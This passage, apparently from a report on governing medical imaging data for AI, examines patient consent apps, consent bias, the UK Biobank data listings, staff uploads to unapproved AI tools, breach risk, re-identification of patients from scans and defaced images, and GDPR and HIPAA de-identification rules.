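Automation probably accounts for most of the time saved. In the usual procedure, clinicians had to find the patient's record, confirm consent and open the image archive by hand, whereas BioWallet did all of this in one request. A hospital could automate these steps without giving patients control. The contract applied its rules when it blocked the five requests, but the test does not show that it would withstand a determined attacker. The researchers also simulated the patients, so the test provides no evidence of how real patients would use the app.

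BioWallet lets patients consent to research, but its developers tested only retrieval for treatment. In their published code, each consent covers one patient and one requester, so five researchers who wanted scans from 4,000 patients would need 20,000 consents. The five could share one identifier, but then the ledger would not show which of them had opened a scan.

### Lost keys, incapacity and death

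A patient who loses the private key in Jabarulla and Lee's system can no longer open or share the encrypted scans. They suggest using biometric data, such as a face scan, to recover keys. BioWallet keeps the key in the phone's protected storage behind a biometric lock. Because institutions store the images, a patient who loses the phone should lose control over permissions but not the images themselves. A thief who got past the lock could grant access in the patient's name until someone revoked the credentials.

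Incapacity is a more serious problem. In BioWallet's own dataset, 82% of patients were on invasive ventilation, which usually requires sedation, when they had their first X-ray, and 32% died in intensive care. Few could have answered a request on a phone. Esperança and colleagues propose an emergency credential, which patients approve in advance and which gives doctors limited access for a short time. It helps only people who set up the app before they fell ill, and it does not settle whether researchers may use the scans.

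Researchers can also ask people in advance what should happen to their data and samples if they die or lose capacity. A long-term health study in northern Italy put this question to more than 13,000 people, as Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) describe in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*. About 86% wanted researchers to keep using their data and samples, 9% wanted them anonymised and 5% wanted them destroyed. If a patient never made this choice, a legal representative may have to decide. De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, warn that representatives may be more hesitant to agree on someone else's behalf.

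### What patients choose

Many surveys ask people what they would do in theory, but Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research*, studied real decisions. At two academic medical centres in California, 1,246 patients chose which parts of their records to share and with whom, and the centres followed those choices during the study. For CT scans, they chose as follows:

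| Who may use the patient's CT scans | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.9% |
| Researchers at the patient's own institution only | 30.6% |
| Those researchers and other nonprofit institutions | 19.4% |
| All of these and companies | 41.1% |

About 91% of patients would share their CT scans with their own institution, but only about 60% would share them with an outside university and 41% with a company. The figures for X-rays and MRI scans were almost identical. Across the whole record, 73% of patients shared some things and withheld others. This is a strong argument for giving patients more choice than a single yes or no, because some who object to one use might otherwise refuse everything.

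The choices also depended on the form. Kim and colleagues randomly gave patients either a form for ticking what they wanted to share or one for unticking what they wanted to withhold. Patients given the second form shared more. Some patients evidently had no firm preference, so whoever designs the form has some influence over what they share.

Many patients elsewhere are also reluctant to share data with companies. In *The use of personal health information outside the circle of care*, a survey of 222 patients, 83% were comfortable sharing data with researchers at their own hospital, while 51% were uncomfortable sharing it with commercial enterprises. Women interviewed for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were also more reluctant to share data with companies than within health care, although anonymising their mammograms eased their concerns. AI may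 add to the worry. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, Maclean, Aniq and colleagues (2026) surveyed 162 outpatients who came for scans in London, and found that 43% thought AI would make confidential health data less safe, while 15% thought the opposite.

People agree less about whether researchers must ask them each time. In the survey of 222 patients, 56% preferred broad consent, which covers many future projects, and 38% wanted to consent to specific ones. Eikemo, Roten and Vaaler (2022), in *Research based on existing clinical data and biospecimens*, sent questionnaires to 1,049 people who had just left hospital in Norway. Most who replied preferred to be informed, or to hear nothing, rather than be asked for active consent. But participants in *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI*,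 a study about medical imaging, thought that patients should always remain in charge of their data. These studies support giving patients a say, but not requiring their consent for every project.

### Repeated requests

If 50 projects a year needed permission to use a patient's chest CT, she would receive about one request a week. She might start to approve requests without reading them, or ignore them, a problem known as consent fatigue.

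Some patients may not answer even one request. In Kim and colleagues' study, 69% of the 1,800 eligible patients completed their choices, although the researchers offered a $10 gift card for doing so. A hospital that writes to former patients without offering a reward might well get fewer replies.

Mascalzoni and colleagues consider the concern about fatigue largely a misunderstanding. CHRIS uses dynamic consent, in which participants set their preferences online and can change them at any time. They agree to broad areas of research, so they do not have to approve every project. Of the 13,393 participants, only 22 changed a choice between 2011 and 2018. The others may have been satisfied, or may rarely have thought about their choices. The participants were also volunteers who had visited a study centre and could talk to its staff, unlike most people whose scans are in a hospital archive.

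The CHRIS results suggest that standing preferences can spare patients most requests. Ploug points to a similar model, meta consent, in which people choose which kinds of research to approve in general and which should require a separate request. The nodule team might then need to contact only the patients who had asked to decide case by case. But somebody would first have to collect the preferences. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform*, which describes an Australian project, notes that people's willingness to use such a system limits how effective it can be.

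### Biased samples

Asking for consent can skew the training data if some groups agree less often than others. De Man and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in which people were asked to let their health records be reused. In the studies where people had to opt in, an average of 84% did. Those who agreed were more likely to be male, educated and well-off. In the one study that used only an opt-out procedure, which counts people as agreeing unless they object, the consent rate was 97%.

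These averages come from very different studies, so a direct comparison is more informative. An Australian project asked parents for permission to link their children's vaccination and hospital records. Only 21% agreed under opt-in, while 95.6% stayed in under opt-out. Most parents who didn't opt in probably had no strong objection, because few opted out when given an easy way to do so. To get 4,000 scans at these rates, the nodule team would need to contact about 19,000 patients under opt-in and about 4,200 under opt-out.

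Asking more people does not remove the bias. Suppose 10% of patients have old tuberculosis scars, and that 40% of them agree, compared with 80% of everyone else. The share of patients with scars in the training data would be:

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 5.3%

The detector would see about half as many scarred lungs as it should, however many patients the team contacted.

Ploug replies that an unrepresentative sample does not necessarily produce a misleading result, and that researchers can partly correct for differences with statistics. For example, the nodule team could count each scarred scan twice, which would restore the proportions but not supply kinds of scars that none of the willing patients had. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* reports that researchers disagree about how well statistical corrections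 work. The team should at least test the detector on the groups that agreed least often, which requires some of their scans.

*Ethical AI in Healthcare* is more hopeful, arguing that giving patients secure control of their data would encourage more of them to share it and so make AI development more inclusive. This is possible, especially among people who distrust hospitals, but the paper's simulation did not test the idea with real patients.

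### Whether patients should have a veto

Some ethicists conclude that patients should not be able to block safe research. In *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) appeal to a duty of easy rescue, which requires people to help others when doing so requires little sacrifice. They argue that research on records carries little risk and could save lives, and that ethics committees should normally allow low-risk uses without consent.

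Ploug answers that rescuing a drowning child produces a certain and immediate benefit, while a research project may find nothing or never affect treatment. He accepts a general duty to help others, but thinks individuals may choose how to fulfil it, such as by giving money or blood. His argument is persuasive against a duty to join every project, but less so where a project has a clear benefit, strong privacy protection and a real need for representative scans.

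David Larson and colleagues at Stanford University regard scans as a public good once they have served their purpose in the patient's care, according to RSNA's *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era*. Under their framework, hospitals could share de-identified scans without individual consent, and would not necessarily have to let patients opt out. Hospitals could not sell the data, and recipients could not try to identify anyone. This would avoid consent bias, but patients would depend entirely on hospitals and recipients to follow these rules.

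### Delegation to an intermediary

Patients who want control without weekly requests for permission could appoint an intermediary to decide for them. A patient might tell the intermediary to approve university research on cancer, refuse companies and ask her about anything else. *The Academic Viewpoint on Patient Data Ownership* describes MIDATA, a Swiss nonprofit cooperative that stores people's health data and lets them choose which projects may use it. They can also become members and help run the cooperative, which spends any profits on its own upkeep or on research.

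*Evolution of Health Information Sharing Between Health Care Organizations* notes that a hospital or software company might also operate a patient's wallet, the software that holds her permissions, on her behalf. If Hospital A runs the wallets and approves requests by its own rules, the result is much like federation. If one company holds the keys of 100,000 patients, its administrator account becomes as dangerous as the one a shared ledger was meant to remove.

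Delegation still lets patients choose an intermediary that shares their views and leave if they are dissatisfied, which a compulsory custodian does not. But people who ignore requests about their scans may not appoint an intermediary either. Someone else would have to set a default for whether researchers may use those people's scans, and if the Australian parents are typical, that default could apply to most scans.

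## Does distributed control prevent the misuse that occurs?

The main argument for spreading control among institutions is that a single administrator is a single point of failure. The strength of this argument depends partly on how people misuse health data. An outsider may break in through a software flaw. Someone may corrupt an administrator account and use it to grant access. Or someone may misuse legitimate access, as the doctoral student would if she sold the chest CTs the hospitals approved for her project. Dividing the administrator's powers directly addresses only the second of these.

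### The UK Biobank listings

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data, including MRI scans, on 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. It works much like a custodian, because it alone decides who may use the data. From 2012, approved researchers downloaded de-identified data to their own computers, under a contract that required them to keep the data secure and delete it when the project ended. In 2021, UK Biobank opened a cloud system, the Research Analysis Platform, to all its researchers. In 2024, it required them to work there, with limited exceptions, and blocked downloads of participants' data.

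The block had a gap because researchers still had to take out their results, and nobody checked whether a file labelled as results contained individual participants' records. In March 2026 the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that the platform seemed to lack such checks.

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 seemingly relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

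In June, UK Biobank (2026) published an investigation by its Oversight Committee. The listing in the email offered records on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. The committee traced it to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in with a registered colleague's account. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had also used a registered researcher's account. Both had altered the data and exported the altered data from the platform.

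The third listing remains unexplained. A screenshot in it showed participant codes from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital contacted the seller and then examined a dataset, but that dataset came from a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned Beijing Chao-Yang and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital, but may reconsider when the investigation ends.

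These findings changed the first official account. Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026) records the minister Ian Murray telling the House of Commons on 23 April that the three institutions had probably downloaded the datasets themselves. The institutions had approval, but in at least two cases the people who took the data did not. Even the later account is uncertain, because the committee relied heavily on explanations from the hospitals that it could not verify. Murray told the Commons that UK Biobank had also suspended Yale University over a data breach, so the problem is not confined to China.

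### What the listings exposed

The records used codes instead of names and contained no addresses, full dates of birth or NHS numbers. Murray said they might include month and year of birth, lifestyle, blood measurements, mental health and other health outcomes. He would not guarantee that nobody could identify a participant from them. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

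There is no evidence that the exports included scans. The Oversight Committee describes the data in all three cases as tabular (rows and columns of values), and neither the committee nor Murray mentions images. This does not completely rule out images, because UK Biobank's staff saw only screenshots of part of the data in the largest listing, and Murray said the charity could not be entirely sure what the listings had included.

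Some early coverage went further than the evidence. The Next Web's headline was *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*, but UK Biobank has never let researchers download whole genome sequences, and the committee does not report any in the listings.

The case is still relevant to imaging, because a team training AI on scans would use the same accounts and export route. The team might also be freer to download data. Imaging researchers outside the UK objected to working only on the platform because it lacked tools for analysing images, and UK Biobank responded by creating exemptions from the download ban. About 200 institutions held exemptions in June 2026, though not necessarily all for imaging.

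### Earlier leaks from downloaded copies

UK Biobank's data had already leaked many times through carelessness. Journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers posted participants' data along with it on GitHub, a code-sharing website. According to The Next Web, UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025 asking it to remove data. One file contained hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 participants.

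The Oversight Committee blames the many copies that researchers had legitimately downloaded. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. UK Biobank therefore had central control over who received the data but very little over where they went next. If researchers could work only on the platform, they would have no copy to post by mistake.

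### The suspension and the new export checks

UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers on 23 April, nine days after the tip-off. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, announced a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of exports.

A size limit is a crude way to control exports, especially for AI. A table with 20 five-character entries for each of 500,000 people takes up about 50 megabytes, while a fairly small image model with 25 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up about 100 megabytes. A limit high enough for the nodule team to export its detector would therefore also let a thief export the table.

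The Oversight Committee wanted the platform to stay closed until UK Biobank had a system for checking the contents of exported files. UK Biobank estimates that checking everything by hand would require more than 80 full-time staff, so it plans to automate most of the work in the first half of 2027.

UK Biobank's platform has taken longer to reopen than planned. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a notice to researchers, described a phased return from September, at first without downloads of results. Institutions would also have to confirm that they had deleted data from finished projects. By 22 October, an outside security firm had approved the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that supply health records, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). A University of Manchester notice for an event on 16 December, *UoM UK Biobank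 Users Dec meeting* (2026), refers to a staged reopening.

The long closure is an argument for federation because federation can limit the disruption caused by a fault, but it doesn't show that federation prevents misuse. More than 28,000 researchers lost access to UK Biobank's platform, although very few of them can have been involved in the listings. If Hospital A found a similar fault in a federation, it could disconnect its own scans while Hospitals B and C carried on. But if all three hospitals had the same fault, someone would have to persuade each of them to disconnect, whereas UK Biobank could close everything at once.

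### Would another arrangement have stopped the exports?

UK Biobank already had a central custodian, which did not prevent the misuse. The investigation found no sign that anyone had corrupted an administrator. An ordinary account was enough, because its user could access records on half a million people and export them under another label. Any account with the same permissions could have been misused in the same way.

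A stricter custodian could have prevented most of the damage. The European Health Data Space will require access bodies to review what leaves their secure processing environments, and UK Biobank had no equivalent check. The Oversight Committee expects that once UK Biobank has one, an incident like this "should no longer be possible". This is slightly too confident, since a user could still photograph the screen or hide records in a file that passes the check, but taking 500,000 records by either method would be much harder than downloading a table.

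A custodian could also limit each account to the data its project needs. If the nodule team's account can open only the 4,000 chest CTs it needs, somebody who borrows the student's login cannot take the rest of the archive. By contrast, UK Biobank has supplied broad datasets since 2016–17 so that researchers can explore them without a specific question in mind.

Federation would have helped only if the hospitals had granted different permissions. Suppose ten hospitals each held 50,000 of the records. An account approved by one hospital could expose 50,000 people, but an account approved by all ten could expose all 500,000. Researchers join a federation because they want data from many hospitals, so the most useful projects would tend to have accounts that could expose the most people.

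The rules for using the data matter more than the number of hospitals that hold it. On Cancer Image Europe, a hospital can restrict researchers to running authorised programs on its scans, so that they cannot see or download the scans themselves. This restriction would have made it difficult to relabel patients' records as results. However, a central platform could impose the same restriction, and a federated hospital that let researchers download scans freely would have the problem UK Biobank had when researchers could download its data.

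A shared ledger would probably have approved the login. The smart contract would have found a valid permission for the registered researcher, and every institution's copy would have recorded that researcher's name instead of the postgraduate's. Requiring two hospitals to sign each permission would not have changed this if both considered the project sound. A contract that also scored behaviour, like the one Kirubakaran and Vijayarajan designed for retinal photographs, might have flagged an unusual location or burst of requests, but would have been less likely to flag a colleague working from the same hospital at the usual hours.

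UK Biobank found the projects behind the listings without a ledger. Its analysts compared participant codes in the sellers' samples with its own records of what each project had received. This identified a project, and the hospitals then had to work out who had used the account.

Under patient control, people could have refused to share their records with certain institutions or countries, which would have made the exported file smaller. But UK Biobank's participants had volunteered for health research by scientists around the world, so many would presumably have approved a project that appeared legitimate. Withdrawing consent cannot retrieve an exported file. By 22 May, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw, fully or partly, after hearing about the listings, though some others had not yet decided.

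### Radiology information in unapproved AI tools

The Weill Cornell case is closer to diagnostic AI. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports that people entered information about radiology patients into AI tools without their permission. The information came from Weill Cornell Imaging at NewYork-Presbyterian and from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital. Weill Cornell Medicine, an academic medical centre in New York, discovered this on 6 September 2026 and published a notice 60 days later. It has not named the people involved, but its decision to suspend the research and give staff more training suggests they worked there.

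The information included diagnoses, treatment plans, dates, medical record numbers and accession numbers, which a hospital uses to find a particular imaging exam. It did not include names, addresses or Social Security numbers. The published list does not mention the images themselves. Weill Cornell found no evidence of misuse or unauthorised access, and asked for the data to be deleted.

This case is awkward for supporters of federation because the misuse began at the institutions that held the data. Keeping an archive on site does not stop an employee from copying text from it into an outside service. Federation relies on each hospital to supervise its own staff, so it would not have prevented the incident, though it would have limited it to the hospitals where those staff had access.

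A custodian could have prevented this if the information had been available to the researchers only inside a secure processing environment that blocked connections to outside AI tools. But hospitals need their own records for treatment, and if the researchers took the information from those clinical systems, a custodian for research data could not have intervened.

A ledger has the same weakness. If the hospital's archive had written to it, it could have recorded that someone opened a patient's exam, but not that the person then copied the details elsewhere. Patient control would have depended on the researchers asking for consent, which they failed to do under the existing policy. A technical barrier could have enforced a patient's refusal, but only if it also covered staff with clinical access.

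A similar incident occurred at Johns Hopkins, a university and hospital group in Baltimore. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* (Diaz, 2026) reports that a worker uploaded data to an AI tool that the institution had not approved. Johns Hopkins investigated and offered the patients credit monitoring. The implications for access control are the same whether or not the upload included scans, because a person with access sent data to a service outside the institution's control.

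Hospitals can deal with this problem more directly by blocking unapproved AI services on their networks, restricting copying from clinical systems and offering staff an approved tool for the same work. Offering an approved tool may be especially useful, because some staff probably use outside tools for convenience and would use a safe one if they had it. All four arrangements would need such measures.

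### Staff who look without a reason

Much misuse involves neither research nor AI. On 12 November 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, warned hospitals about staff who look at medical records out of curiosity. It counted more than 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations between January and mid-October (ICO, *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping*, 2026). Some staff had looked up people they knew, and others had shared what they found.

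The ICO wrote to more than 200 senior health leaders, asking them to confirm personally that their organisations control access, look for suspicious use, train staff and act on violations. It expected leaders who had not reviewed these measures in the past six months to do so within three months. The regulator can prosecute individuals, but it has prosecuted only 16 health care staff for such violations in the past decade.

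International Business Times UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026) reports that NHS trusts have investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 and referred 409, or 14%, to the ICO. Some of the other cases may have been too minor to refer, so the low share does not prove that trusts hid serious breaches. The figures also cover medical records in general and do not show how often staff open scans without a reason. But monitoring varied between trusts, which shows a weakness of leaving supervision to each hospital. A trust that rarely checks its logs will find few violations, so its record will look better than the record of a trust that checks every day.

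A research custodian would do little about misuse by hospital staff, because they already have access for patient care. Federation would leave the hospital solely responsible for dealing with it. A shared ledger could make it harder for a hospital to hide improper access, but someone would still have to recognise that the access was improper.

Patient control could help most with this kind of misuse. A consent app like BioWallet would stop a nurse from looking up a neighbour, because the neighbour would normally not have agreed. However, the hospital would have to require consent in its everyday systems and allow exceptions for emergencies. It could get much of the same protection without patient control by using attribute-based access control to check whether the nurse is currently treating the patient.

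### Outside attacks and corrupted administrators

The UK Biobank exports and the uploads at the American hospitals did not require an administrator's powers, and neither does reading a neighbour's record. These incidents are therefore weak evidence that dividing those powers would prevent the misuse that is coming to light.

They also do not prove that corrupt administrators are rare. Incidents become public only if someone detects and discloses them, and a corrupt administrator is unusually well placed to prevent that, for example by deleting log entries. Even the UK Biobank exports came to light through a tip. UK Biobank was already paying a company to search the internet for its data, but an independent expert who advised the Oversight Committee warned that it might never have noticed the listings without the tip.

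The financial thefts that Lamby and colleagues cite show that criminals target privileged accounts, but not how often they would do so in health care. Attacks on shared suppliers are more direct evidence of the danger of concentration, because one break-in can harm patients of several hospitals. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which provides pathology services, such as blood tests, in southeast London, in what The Next Web describes as a ransomware attack. It disrupted services for weeks, and the attackers published patient data from two NHS trusts, Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital.

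This is good evidence against gathering data in one place without excellent security, but weaker evidence for a consortium blockchain, because the attackers did not need to misuse the rules for granting research access. If Hospitals A, B and C managed permissions on a ledger but stored their scans with one supplier, someone who broke into the supplier's storage could copy the scans without going through the ledger. Keeping the scans at separate hospitals would limit such an attack, regardless of who decided on access.

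### One large breach or many smaller ones

Suppose a central archive holds scans from a million patients and has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes them all. The alternative is for ten hospitals to keep the scans of 100,000 patients each. The hospitals have less money for security, so each has a 3% chance of a breach that exposes all its patients. If the breaches are independent, the two arrangements compare as follows:

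| | One archive | Ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 1% | 26% |
| Average number of patients exposed per year | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Patients exposed in one breach | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

The percentages are invented, but the relationship holds in general. If *N* is the total number of patients and *p* is the yearly chance of a breach at each site, the average number of patients exposed per year is *N* × *p*, however many sites share the patients. Splitting the archive makes each breach smaller, but it reduces the average number exposed only if the hospitals are more secure than the archive they replace.

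There are still good reasons to prefer smaller breaches. A leak of a million people's scans could destroy public support for research, while a leak at one hospital might not. A large archive may also attract more capable attackers, which would make a breach more likely than its defences alone would suggest. Under distributed control, though, patients of the hospital with the weakest defences would bear more risk than everyone else.

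The calculation also assumes that a breach at one hospital does not make a breach at another more likely. This is often unrealistic, because hospitals use the same software and suppliers. The Next Web notes that WannaCry, a malicious program that spread in 2017, hit 80 NHS organisations. These organisations were managed separately, but that did not protect them. If ten federated hospitals installed the same node software and it had a serious flaw, an attacker might be able to enter all ten.

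## Does keeping images in the hospital protect patients' privacy?

Federated learning appeals to hospitals partly because the scans never leave. If the nodule team trains its detector at Hospitals A, B and C, the university never holds a copy it could lose, sell or post online by mistake. Patients may still be exposed in two ways. Someone who works with the scans inside a hospital's system may be able to tell whose they are, even after staff have removed the names. The model updates that leave the hospital also contain some information about the scans.

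### Headers, dates and text in the picture

Removing the name from a DICOM file leaves other clues to the patient's identity, such as dates and serial numbers in the header and, in some images, text in the picture itself. These are easy to miss in a large collection. In 2017 Google and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) cancelled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before publication, after the NIH warned that the images still contained personal information. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) recount the incident in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*.

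Software can do much of this cleaning. *Evaluating the impact of different deface algorithms on deep learning segmentation software* describes a commercial program that clears identifiers from the header, hides text in the picture and randomly shifts each patient's dates while keeping the intervals between them. The nodule team would need those intervals to measure how fast a nodule had grown.

These clues are separate from the anatomy, so software can delete them without harming the scan. But the anatomy also identifies people, and the model has to learn from it.

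### Faces in head scans

A detailed head scan includes the skin, so software can rebuild an image of the patient's face. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, photographed 84 volunteers who had recently had a head MRI. They compared the photographs with faces rebuilt from the scans using commercial Microsoft software, which ranked the right scan first for 70 of the 84 (83%). An earlier study, using software from 2008, had matched only 27.5% of faces rebuilt from CT scans. By 2022 the match rate had reached 97% to 98% for MRI and 78% for CT, according to *Development of a defacing algorithm to protect the privacy*.

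Microsoft has since restricted its face-recognition service, but free software can also re-identify people from their images. *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants* (Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues, 2025) tested several free packages on 182 people, and the best matched 58% to 59% of them.

These tests were fairly easy for the software because everyone photographed had a scan in a small set. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* notes that it is much easier to find a known person in a study than to match an unknown scan to one person out of everyone in the world.

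Hospitals can also remove or blur the face before sharing a scan, which is called defacing. In a follow-up by Schwarz's group with 157 participants, the software matched only 3% to 10% of defaced scans, depending on the defacing tool. The rate rose to between 28% and 38% when the researchers filled in the missing parts with an average face.

Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024) argue in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* that even these rates exaggerate the danger, because a real attacker would have to search many more people. In their simulations, accuracy for defaced scans dropped from 9.6% among 157 people to 0.8% among 6,500, roughly the number of Black women aged 25 to 29 in the Pittsburgh area. It was 0.03% among all 865,000 adults there aged 20 to 49. When the missing parts of the face were filled in, accuracy was still 8.6% among the 6,500, which the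 researchers consider concerning.

The simulation used random numbers in place of faces, so it is better evidence of the trend than of the exact rates. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't know who took part. Someone who knows that a colleague joined a study of 157 people only has to search those 157. The simulation also provides no evidence that undefaced scans are safe.

Defacing can also damage the scan. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy*, compared four tools on scans of patients with brain or head and neck cancer. They used the AUC to measure how well face-recognition software could match a defaced scan to its original, so a lower score means better privacy. The tool that protected privacy best overall scored 0.61 to 0.74, but it changed the volume of the mouth cavity by an average of 87% in the brain patients.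 A commercial tool scored 0.59 to 0.80 and preserved the volumes. This trade-off is acceptable for brain research. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative adopted a tool that left the brain untouched in every test image (*Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4*). The trade-off is much harder to accept for AI that detects jaw tumours.

### Matching one scan to another

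Chest CTs normally show no face, so the nodule team avoids that problem. But ribs, lungs and sinuses also differ from person to person, and software can use them to tell that two scans come from the same patient.

Using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, Packhäuser and colleagues built software that decided whether two X-rays came from the same person with an AUC of 0.994. A version of it still recognised 86% of same-patient pairs taken 12 years apart. New diseases made almost no difference, because the software relied mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs.

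Even with an AUC this high, the software wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different people at the threshold that Packhäuser and colleagues used. Comparing one X-ray with an image of each patient in the collection would produce about 550 false matches. Ranking the candidates works much better. In *Few-Shot Fingerprinting Subject Re-Identification in 3D-MRI and 2D-X-Ray*, Alves, Gorgi Zadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier software on sets of 1,000 people with one reference image each. It ranked the right person first 98.5% of the time, compared with 92.3% for their own simpler software.

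Alves and colleagues also reached 98.9% on brain MRI scans from sets of 100 people. This result is less worrying than it looks, because they matched different types of MRI image of the same patient, which probably came from one visit. Heinrich's *Automatic Personal Identification Using a Single MRI Slice* (2026) is a better test. It searched for single slices from the latest examinations of 112 people in a database of 5,770 people, which included the 112 people's earlier examinations but none of their scans from the same day. A slice through the maxillary sinuses, the hollows behind the cheeks, identified 107 of the 112 (96%). Combining slices from four regions raised this to 110. One of the two people missed was a teenager whose earlier scan was taken at age ten.

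Defacing may not prevent this kind of matching, because it leaves much of the inner anatomy intact. Heinrich could still match several slices after removing the face and skull, but he tested only one examination against a reduced set of candidates, which is too little to estimate how often matching would succeed. He also notes that the method has worked on CT scans of the body. There is little reason to expect the nodule team's chest CTs to be safer than X-rays, which show much less anatomy.

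To identify a patient by matching scans, an attacker needs another scan of that patient with the name attached, which most people can't get. But another hospital that treated the patient would have one, and an insurer might. If Hospital B's staff had access to Hospital A's de-identified scans, they could search them for their own patients and learn what Hospital A had diagnosed. Members of a federation are therefore better placed than most outsiders to re-identify patients.

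### Changing the X-ray itself

If anatomy identifies people, another option is to alter it. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026), in *LAPIS*, trained software to compress a chest X-ray into a set of numbers, separate those that seem to carry identity, and replace them with a blend from two other patients before rebuilding the image. They gave the attacker examples of altered X-rays to learn from, as a determined attacker would have. They then trained a diagnostic model on each version of the images and tested it on real X-rays:

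| Version of the X-rays | AUC for matching to another X-ray of the same patient | AUC for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.974 | 0.812 |
| Compressed and rebuilt, with nothing replaced | 0.961 | 0.798 |
| PriCheXy-Net, an earlier method that warps the anatomy | 0.826 | 0.768 |
| LAPIS | 0.791 | 0.786 |

LAPIS made matching much harder but far from impossible. Paul and colleagues report that it reduced diagnostic performance by 0.012, but they measured this against the rebuilt images. If a hospital gave researchers altered X-rays in place of the originals, the reduction would be 0.026. The loss was larger for some diseases, including emphysema. The images were also only 256 pixels wide, so the test provides little evidence about small nodules, which would cover only a few pixels.

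Patients who have had many scans give an attacker more chances of a match, and they usually have more sensitive medical information to protect. People with repeated X-rays had an abnormal finding in 50% of their images, compared with 27% for people with only one X-ray.

### Pseudonymised and anonymised data in EU law

These results matter legally because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover anonymised data. Whether data counts as anonymised depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, given the cost, time and technology required. Pseudonymised data normally remains personal data, so research on it needs a legal basis, usually explicit consent.

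Lawyers long disagreed about whose ability to identify patients determines whether coded scans are personal data. Hospital A keeps the list that connects its codes to names, so it can identify its patients. If that makes the scans personal data for everyone who holds them, they are personal data at the university too, but if only the university's own ability counts, they may be anonymous there.

The EU's Court of Justice favoured the second view on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data*, an EU body that deals with failing banks had passed coded comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders to Deloitte. The court held that such comments might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of finding out who wrote them.

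The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national data-protection authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR, built on this ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that under the draft, the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, and that the final version will replace a 2014 opinion.

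According to William Fry's *The EDPB's anonymisation standard*, one of the draft's criteria for anonymous data is whether somebody could link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same person in another dataset. Chest X-rays will often fail this criterion if the user has other X-rays of the same patients. Data that fails may still be anonymous, because the next step is to analyse whether the link would allow anyone to single out or identify the person. The result will depend heavily on what else the user holds, so the X-rays might pass at a university with no other scans but not at Hospital B.

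The law could still change, because the European Commission has proposed writing parts of the court's ruling into the definition of personal data. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* notes that the EDPB opposed this, even though its own draft guidelines follow the ruling.

### De-identification in US law

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) rules give hospitals two ways to de-identify data, which they can then share freely (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*). Under the first, a statistical expert determines that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small" and documents why.

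The second method, known as safe harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, device serial numbers and all dates except the year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains. The list includes full-face photographs and "any comparable images", and experts at the National Cancer Institute workshop discussed whether a head scan counts as a comparable image. The list also includes biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, but does not mention ribs or sinuses.

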